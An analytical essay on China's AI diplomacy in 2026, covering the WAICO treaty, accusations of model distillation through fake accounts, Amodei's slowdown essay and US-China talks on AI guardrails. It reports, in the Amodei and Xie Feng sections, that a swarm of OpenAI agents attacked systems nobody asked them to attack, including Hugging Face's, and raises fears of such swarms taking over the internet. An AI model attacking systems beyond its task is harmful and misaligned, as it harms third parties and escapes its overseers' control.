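According to *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, representatives of 29 countries signed a treaty in Shanghai on 16 July 2026 to establish the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), with UN Secretary-General António Guterres present. Li Qiang had proposed the organisation a year earlier.

Xi Jinping opened the World AI Conference the next day. He called WAICO "an important milestone in the history of AI development" and a Chinese response to the Global South, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). Caixin Global's *China launches Shanghai based AI governance body with 29 founding nations* (2026) lists his more specific promises. Over five years, China would offer developing countries 5,000 training places, open AI cooperation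 centres with regional blocs such as the African Union, and provide an AI weather-warning system to 30 countries. The training offer is modest, at about 1,000 places a year for the whole developing world, but outsiders will be able to count the places.

Guterres called WAICO a "natural development" of Xi's 2023 Initiative, according to Xinhua. He also said that "every nation needs a seat at the table" and that a handful of countries or companies could not govern AI, a warning that also applies to China. Caixin Global reported that he also praised China's open-source models and wanted countries to recognise one another's standards for testing and liability. His presence was valuable to Beijing, but it did not make WAICO a UN body or commit any UN member to join.

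Magliveras, a professor of international law in Greece, has examined the treaty article by article (2026). Its aims are to make AI available to all, widen cooperation, narrow the gap between rich and poor countries, and deal with AI's risks. WAICO is to match countries that need AI with suppliers, support training and open-source work, and "align and coordinate" members' strategies, rules and technical standards. The treaty limits WAICO to civilian AI, so it cannot address Western concerns about China's military plans.

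A Council of all members will make WAICO's decisions and a Secretariat will carry them out. Two-thirds of the members must be present for the Council to meet. It must first seek consensus, but if that fails, it can decide by a two-thirds vote of those present and voting. Members pay yearly contributions on a scale taken from the Universal Postal Union, and WAICO may also accept money from companies, individuals and other governments if the Council approves. Any state can apply to join, and a member can leave after giving at least a year's notice.

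SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026), from a European project that follows Chinese standards policy, lists the first 37 signatories:

| Region | Signed on 16 July | Signed later |
|---|---|---|
| Asia (including Russia) | Cambodia, China, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar, Oman, Pakistan, Russia, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan | Brunei, Iran, Vietnam |
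| Africa | Algeria, Cameroon, Ethiopia, Kenya, Lesotho, Mozambique, Republic of the Congo, Senegal, South Africa, Zambia | Sudan, Tanzania, Togo |
| Americas | Brazil, Cuba, Nicaragua, Venezuela | Dominica |
| Europe | Belarus, Serbia | Georgia |

Fudan University (2026) records that all the later signatories except Dominica signed on 31 July. No major Western democracy was among the founders, according to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026). Germany and South Korea, which attended the 2025 roundtable on the proposal, are missing from SESEC's list. So are India and the United Arab Emirates, although both belong to BRICS. But the members include Brazil, South Africa and Indonesia, so the organisation is not limited to China's closest friends or to authoritarian states.

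China's legislature ratified the treaty on 6 November, Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026) reported. Three days later, the Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that China was the first country to ratify it and that WAICO had 38 founding members, according to the business news outlet Yicai. He still spoke of preparations to get the organisation running. The treaty takes effect after three ratifications, but there seems to have been no second one by early December. Magliveras notes that this low threshold lets WAICO begin early but could leave it with very few members at first.

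### Who would control it

Western doubts about WAICO mostly concern Chinese influence. In *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026), the British think tank Chatham House connects the organisation with the appeal of cheap Chinese models that anyone can download and modify, and sees both as part of a bid to set the rules with the Global South's help. *China's Pivot on Global AI* (Basu, 2026) describes a wider change in Chinese diplomacy, from building infrastructure and promoting technical standards to reshaping the norms and institutions of AI governance. The harshest criticism comes from the American analyst Patrick Cronin, who warns in *How US Can Counter China's Emerging Tech Trap* of a "tech trap" more consequential than the debt trap that critics blame on the Belt and Road.

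The treaty gives these critics some support, because it puts the headquarters in Shanghai and makes aligning rules and standards one of WAICO's tasks. Magliveras calls WAICO a project "devised and so far executed by one state". But he mentions no veto or extra votes for China when he describes the voting rules, so the other members could outvote it. Much will depend on who pays, who drafts the proposals and whose models members use, which the treaty cannot settle in advance.

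Cronin's "trap" is a prediction that could not yet be tested, because WAICO had no projects. Members can leave, and a country that has downloaded an open model can keep running it without the supplier's consent. Dependence is more likely to come from data centres, technical support and shared standards. Cronin's case would be stronger if Beijing restricted exports of its most advanced models. Asia Society mentions reports that Beijing was considering this, although the heads of Chinese AI companies said they had felt no pressure to close their models.

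The smaller members also have their own aims. Kazakhstan's president offered to host a regional office, and Cambodia's prime minister asked for wider access to advanced models and computing power, according to Caixin Global. An Asian diplomat quoted in TNW's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) was less enthusiastic about China's role, saying that China "portrays itself as speaking up for developing countries".

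Xue answered one of the doubts at the end of July in an interview with *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper (translated in Pekingnology, 2026). He called the idea that WAICO was meant to replace the United Nations in some areas "a complete misconception". He said the UN has 193 members, convening power and legitimacy, while WAICO would help turn ideas into action. Under the treaty, WAICO is to promote convergence with the UN's work on AI, which is consistent with his answer. But Basu and Chatham House are worried about influence over the rules, and an organisation can complement the UN while giving its founder more influence over them. Xue openly acknowledged another Chinese interest, saying he expected Chinese companies to find business in the countries they helped and to bring useful ideas home.

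### Xue's "leading group"

In the same interview, Xue said that China was "in the leading group" of an industrial revolution driven by AI and had a responsibility to explore the way forward. He saw little reason to expect more from the United States on global governance, and thought this made "China's leadership all the more important". He also thought perhaps only China and the United States had the talent and computing power to develop the largest models.

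This partly fits what he said at the Capitol, since a leading group can have several members and no final winner, and he wanted China to lead mainly in governance. But the emphasis was very different. In April he told Americans that companies were the real competitors and that newcomers might overtake them. In July he told a Chinese newspaper that two countries were at the frontier, and he counted China's AI companies as part of its national capacity to lead.

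Xue came even closer to the language of competition in a speech that Tsinghua published on 30 July. In Pekingnology's translation, which he reviewed, he suggested that the next stage of "AI competition" may be between whole industrial and social systems. He wanted China to build a system that would help it go from a technology follower to "a shaper of global technological development". All these views are consistent if Xue rejects only the idea of a two-country race with a single winner. His words in April are therefore poor evidence that China is not competing for the lead.

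## Replies to specific accusations, March to December 2026

While Xue Lan disputed the idea of an AI race, China's ministries answered narrower accusations about hacking, copied models and the danger of a Chinese lead. Some of these concern specific acts by individual companies, so evidence could settle them, unlike arguments about national ambition.

### Cyber operations and military AI in March

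At the start of March 2026, news reports described talks between the US Department of War and leading AI companies. The department wanted tools to automatically search China's power grids, utilities and sensitive networks for flaws it could exploit in a conflict. An unnamed person familiar with the Pentagon's position called this "a response to what's coming out of China and the lack of guardrails".

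Chinese Foreign Ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning answered by calling the United States the leading source of instability in cyberspace (*Foreign Ministry Spokesperson’s Remarks on the U.S. Using AI to Empower Cyberattacks*, 2026). She said that even before the development of AI, the United States had attacked China's critical infrastructure and positioned itself there for later attacks. She also objected that Washington asks technology companies to serve its military aims.

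If Mao is right about the earlier attacks, the American plan is not simply a response to Chinese AI. But she gave no example of them, and American attacks would not rule out Chinese ones. She said nothing about Chinese operations or the missing guardrails. The ministry's title goes further than the reports, which described talks about reconnaissance, not attacks already under way.

Later that month the Defence Ministry spokesman Jiang Bin commented on reports that the Pentagon had demanded unrestricted access to American companies' AI. According to TRT World's *China warns US military use of AI could breach ethical limits*, he opposed using a lead in AI to pursue "absolute military dominance" and said algorithms should not have the power to decide life and death. He warned that the dystopia of the film *The Terminator* could come true.

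Later events supported the report about access. The Next Web wrote in October that Anthropic had asked the government for assurances that it would not use the company's model Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, but the government had refused any restrictions. The dispute does not show that American algorithms were choosing whom to kill. Jiang's demand for human control of weapons repeats China's 2021 position paper. It applies equally to China, whose 2017 plan called for AI in military command and decision-making, but he did not explain how Chinese forces meet it.

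### The charge of copying American models

The next dispute was about distillation, which means training one AI model on the outputs of another to give it some of the other's abilities. In February Anthropic had accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, according to the news site Tokenfeed. Anthropic says that Chinese labs use thousands of fake accounts for this. The figure comes from a competitor, and outsiders would need Anthropic's own records to see how it linked the accounts to the companies.

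In April a White House memo accused China of "large-scale theft" of American AI research. On 24 April the Chinese spokesman Guo Jiakun called American claims about the AI laboratories' intellectual property "utterly groundless", according to Xinhua's *China urges US to stop technological coercion* (2026). He urged Washington to respect facts and discard bias but gave no evidence to rebut the claims.

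The Commerce Ministry gave a fuller answer on 27 July, after senior American officials had called for investigations and raised the possibility of sanctions. The officials said that Chinese companies had trained on American models' outputs and that this was theft, and they implied that it explained how good Chinese models had become. The ministry's arguments, as reported in Xinhua's *China urges U.S. to stop threatening sanctions against Chinese AI firms* (2026), address some of these claims much more than others.

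The ministry first pointed out that Chinese and American companies release their models very close together. Anyone can check the release dates, and a Chinese model that appears a few days after an American one is unlikely to be a copy of it. But its developers could have trained it on an earlier American model, or on the same one if they had access before its general release. If distillation were helping Chinese companies keep up, their releases would also be close to American ones. The relevant dates are those of the training runs, which companies rarely publish.

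The ministry then claimed that some Chinese models already lead, and cited front-end coding (building the parts of a website or app that users see) as an area of progress. This is its best argument. A company that only imitated another model would find it hard to surpass that model, so a real lead, which independent testers could check, would be good evidence of original work. But a company can distil some abilities from another model and develop others itself. A lead in coding would therefore refute the idea that Chinese AI is merely copied, but its developers could still have copied something.

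The spokesperson also said that "many U.S. AI companies" had distilled Chinese models. Xinhua's report names none of them, which makes the claim much harder to test. If the claim is true, Washington would look inconsistent in treating distillation itself as theft, but the Chinese companies could still be at fault. Developers who publish an open model usually let others build on it under a licence, whereas Anthropic's complaint is about fake accounts used to reach a closed model.

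Finally, the ministry cited American businesses. Nearly 200 start-ups had asked their government not to cut off Chinese open models, because losing them would make American companies less competitive. Some large multinationals had called distillation a common technique. These are reasons against sanctions, but they don't refute the accusation, since a start-up could believe it and still want the cheaper model.

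The spokesperson said that the American threats lacked factual and legal grounds, but Xinhua's account includes no outright denial that the companies had trained on the outputs of American models. The spokesperson should also have argued the legal point, since "theft" is a strong word for using text that a model produced for a customer, even a dishonest one. To rebut the factual charge, the companies would have to show that they did not control the accounts or did not use the outputs in training. An independent examination of their training data would be more persuasive than any comparison of release dates.

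In early September, the FBI, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued a joint advisory about extracting abilities from models such as Claude and OpenAI's GPT. Global Times' *US should refrain from making unfounded accusations against China* (2026), citing Reuters, reported that the agencies had named six companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba. The agencies alleged "malicious and targeted distillation activities at an industrial scale".

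Mao Ning replied on 9 September that China's progress came from scientific self-reliance and from openness and cooperation. She said China and the United States were both major AI powers and should work together more. She also said she had not read the specific reports, so her answer was a statement of policy rather than a response to the evidence. Global Times printed that admission, but Xinhua's *Spokesperson dismisses accusations that Chinese AI firms "copy" U.S. technologies* (2026) omits it, which makes her reply read more like a considered rebuttal.

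The Commerce Ministry again called the American claims groundless, while saying that distillation is common among AI companies. These statements are consistent if the ministry means that distillation took place but was not theft. Mao's emphasis on self-reliance suggests instead that Chinese companies had no need to copy. A critic could reasonably ask which of these China is claiming.

### Amodei's essay and the "Cold War playbook"

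Three days after Mao's reply, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), an essay calling for slower development of AI. Most of its argument is about safety and does not depend on China. Amodei wrote that progress had become drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. He was also alarmed that a swarm of OpenAI agents had attacked computer systems nobody had asked them to attack, including those of the model-sharing company Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the internet.

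Amodei thinks that a pause would have achieved little in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. By 2026 he thought an extra year or two of safety work could greatly reduce the risk. His plan has three steps:

1. AI companies give outside evaluators continuing access, much like an employee's, to check their safety practices. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
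2. Companies in democracies agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes agreement difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, with serious attention to how anyone would verify it.

Amodei would limit how far companies in democracies slow down because of China. According to *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026), an American critique that quotes the passage, he would limit the slowdown to the lead that American companies hold over projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party. If they slowed by more, the Chinese projects could overtake them. Amodei expects those projects to run the safety risks that American companies are "carefully preventing". Even if the Chinese projects avoided those risks, he writes, they would be able "to militarily dominate democracies", for example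 with AI-driven drones.

Amodei therefore asked Washington to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China, and to act against smuggling and the remote use of foreign data centres. His reasoning is consistent, because a larger American lead would leave more time for safety work before China caught up. He also accepted that a worldwide slowdown would need China's cooperation, and he was not calling for a race at full speed.

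His contrast between careful American companies and reckless Chinese ones is the weakest part of his argument. His main example of AI out of control is American, and he concedes that similar but milder incidents happened at Anthropic. Bauschard objects that the word "lead" is too vague for the argument. A better model does not by itself produce drones, which also require factories, minerals, energy and trained soldiers. Bauschard accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but finds the step from a Chinese lead to military domination "more asserted than demonstrated".

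Guo Jiakun answered on 14 September that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance. It is not entirely clear whose fears he meant. The Associated Press, in ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026), treated his words as a reply to Amodei's demands about China. But Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026) mentions the call for a slowdown and not the chip restrictions, so a reader could conclude that Guo was dismissing warnings about AI itself. That reading would fit badly with other Chinese statements. Zeng Yi had given much the same warnings, and the head of China's Ministry of State Security had recently called for faster work on a system to manage AI security risks.

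The Commerce Ministry was blunter, calling Amodei's essay "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI" (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). Stan objected that the ministry was treating one executive's blog post as White House policy. The objection is mostly right. The day after the essay appeared, Trump played down calls for government action to slow AI and said that "whoever wins AI, wins". Anthropic was also fighting the Pentagon in court. On chips, however, Amodei wanted Washington to continue an existing policy, and he said he agreed with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about the danger of a Chinese lead.

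An editorial in the state-run Global Times said the essay was "packed with containment provisions targeting China" and amounted to a "Cold War playbook" for AI. The first phrase fairly describes the passages on chips, but the second leaves out most of the essay, including Anthropic's agreement to let outside evaluators into its offices.

Chinese analysts quoted by the newspaper made more specific criticisms. Xiang Ligang, who comments on telecoms policy, saw a contradiction in asking China to cooperate eventually while trying to hold it back. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua, who had argued for cooperation on safety in May, pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open models. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, made a similar complaint from the United States, noting that Anthropic was ahead of its rivals and preparing to sell shares to the public. Anthropic's commercial interest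 is a good reason to want someone else to judge which limits are necessary, but it does not show that the danger is imaginary.

In *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (Chen, 2026), Xin Qiang, deputy director of Fudan University's Center for American Studies, argues that American politicians fear China will catch up faster if they tighten regulation. He says this leads them to focus more on containing China and less on safety. He adds that governance should not be used to "lock in existing technological advantages", because such rivalry makes it harder to agree on common rules.

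Evidence for Xin's account came that same weekend, when House Speaker Mike Johnson said that Congress would not lead on regulating AI safety and warned that losing the American edge over China would threaten national security. Amodei is a partial exception, since he wanted both more safety work and more containment. But Xin's point about locking in an advantage does apply to him, because a slowdown limited to preserving the American lead would leave China in second place while it lasted.

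Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society asked, if Washington wants China's help with safety while restricting its access to computing power, "what exactly does that cooperation look like?" In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, an American proposal, Salib (2026) agrees that Beijing will not accept a deal that keeps it permanently second, but says Washington should be ready to use "the threat of throttling" to encourage a mutual deal. Chinese critics had found a real problem in Amodei's plan, although neither Guo nor the analysts in Global Times said what slowdown, if any, China would accept. The technology analyst Ma Jihua told the newspaper that American action would not constrain China's progress, which does little to reassure anyone worried that one side will slow down alone.

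### Xie Feng's "iron curtain" and the start of talks

Xi Jinping visited Washington less than two weeks later, after months of preparation by the two governments. Trump had begun a state visit to China on 13 May, according to CGTN (2026). Around that time, Xie Feng, China's ambassador to the United States, wrote that zero-sum thinking turns every matter into a "life-and-death gladiatorial contest" (translated in Tracking People's Daily's *Xie Feng*).

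After Xi's visit, Xie gave Newsweek an interview, which the magazine published on 30 September. ChinaTechNews' *China warns US against creating ‘iron curtain’ around AI* (2026), a reprint of a Washington Examiner report, gives its main points. Xie urged Washington not to draw an "iron curtain" around AI and to treat the technology as a new frontier for cooperation. He wanted both countries to install "guardrails and brakes". Unlike Xue in April, he did not reject the word "race". He said relations should be "a race of catching up with one another" and not a wrestling match with a winner and a loser.

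Xie also cited the Hugging Face incident, but drew the opposite lesson to Amodei's. Hugging Face had used a Chinese open model to stop the attack by OpenAI's agents, and Xie took this as proof that "open source and openness do not create insecurity". The incident does show that an open model can help a defender in a real attack, but not that attackers won't use such models too. Xie's example is also awkward for China, whose internet regulator had banned Hugging Face in 2023.

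In its account of the September summit, the White House announced a channel for discussing AI incidents and said the leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. China also announced the channel. When reporters asked Guo about it, he said only that Beijing was willing to hold a dialogue and keep communicating on the issue, the Russian state outlet Sputnik reported. Xie, who still used the term "AI" rather than "super intelligence", was more definite. He told Newsweek that the countries had agreed on the channel, had held "the first AI Dialogue" and would hold another round in November.

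The two governments had already held official talks on AI in Geneva in 2024, so by "first" Xie presumably meant the first round of a new series. The channel resembles what Xiao recommended in May. Yicai Global's *Fiercer China-US AI Rivalry Calls for Closer Cooperation*, a Chinese opinion article from 2 November, also discusses Xiao's problem of telling a malfunction from a deliberate attack, and adds that criminals could be to blame.

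The Foreign Ministry softened its tone, but the Commerce Ministry did not. In March and April the Foreign Ministry spoke of American cyberattacks and "coercion". By 9 September Mao was stressing that both countries were major AI powers, and on 14 September Guo criticised fear-mongering in general terms. Such restraint is normal before a state visit, so it may have little to do with AI. The Commerce Ministry accused Washington of seeking "hegemony" in July and again ten days before the visit began.

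Xie's language hardly changed. In a speech to American business leaders on 17 June, he warned against an "iron curtain" and an AI version of "Star Wars", according to the Chinese technology outlet TMTPost. He also asked both countries to make good use of their government dialogue on AI. On 23 September he wrote in *People's Daily* against a "silicon curtain", TMTPost reported. By the end of the month he could cite actual meetings as proof that cooperation was possible, but he still warned that "technological decoupling" would create risk.

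In the Yicai article, Zhang Yue was franker about rivalry than the officials were. He thought it unrealistic to expect either country to stop competing in advanced chips, leading models or military technology. He proposed "competitive red lines and a cooperation list", under which strict restrictions would remain on military AI and advanced chip design. This is a notable concession from a Chinese commentator because Beijing has often condemned American limits on chips.

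Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. Their published agreements, which also involved Vladimir Putin, concerned energy and nuclear risks, according to Scripps News' *Trump, Xi and Putin announce agreements after historic meeting in China* (2026). On AI, Trump said he and Xi had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, Catherine Thorbecke wrote in December in *The AI arms race has a new front*. Bessent was more specific, saying the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI.

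In China's account, which Thorbecke also quotes, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". This is compatible with Bessent's version but broader, and could describe almost any safety policy. Voice of America did not find Bessent's agreement in any of the written statements released after the talks, so neither government has a text to hold the other to.
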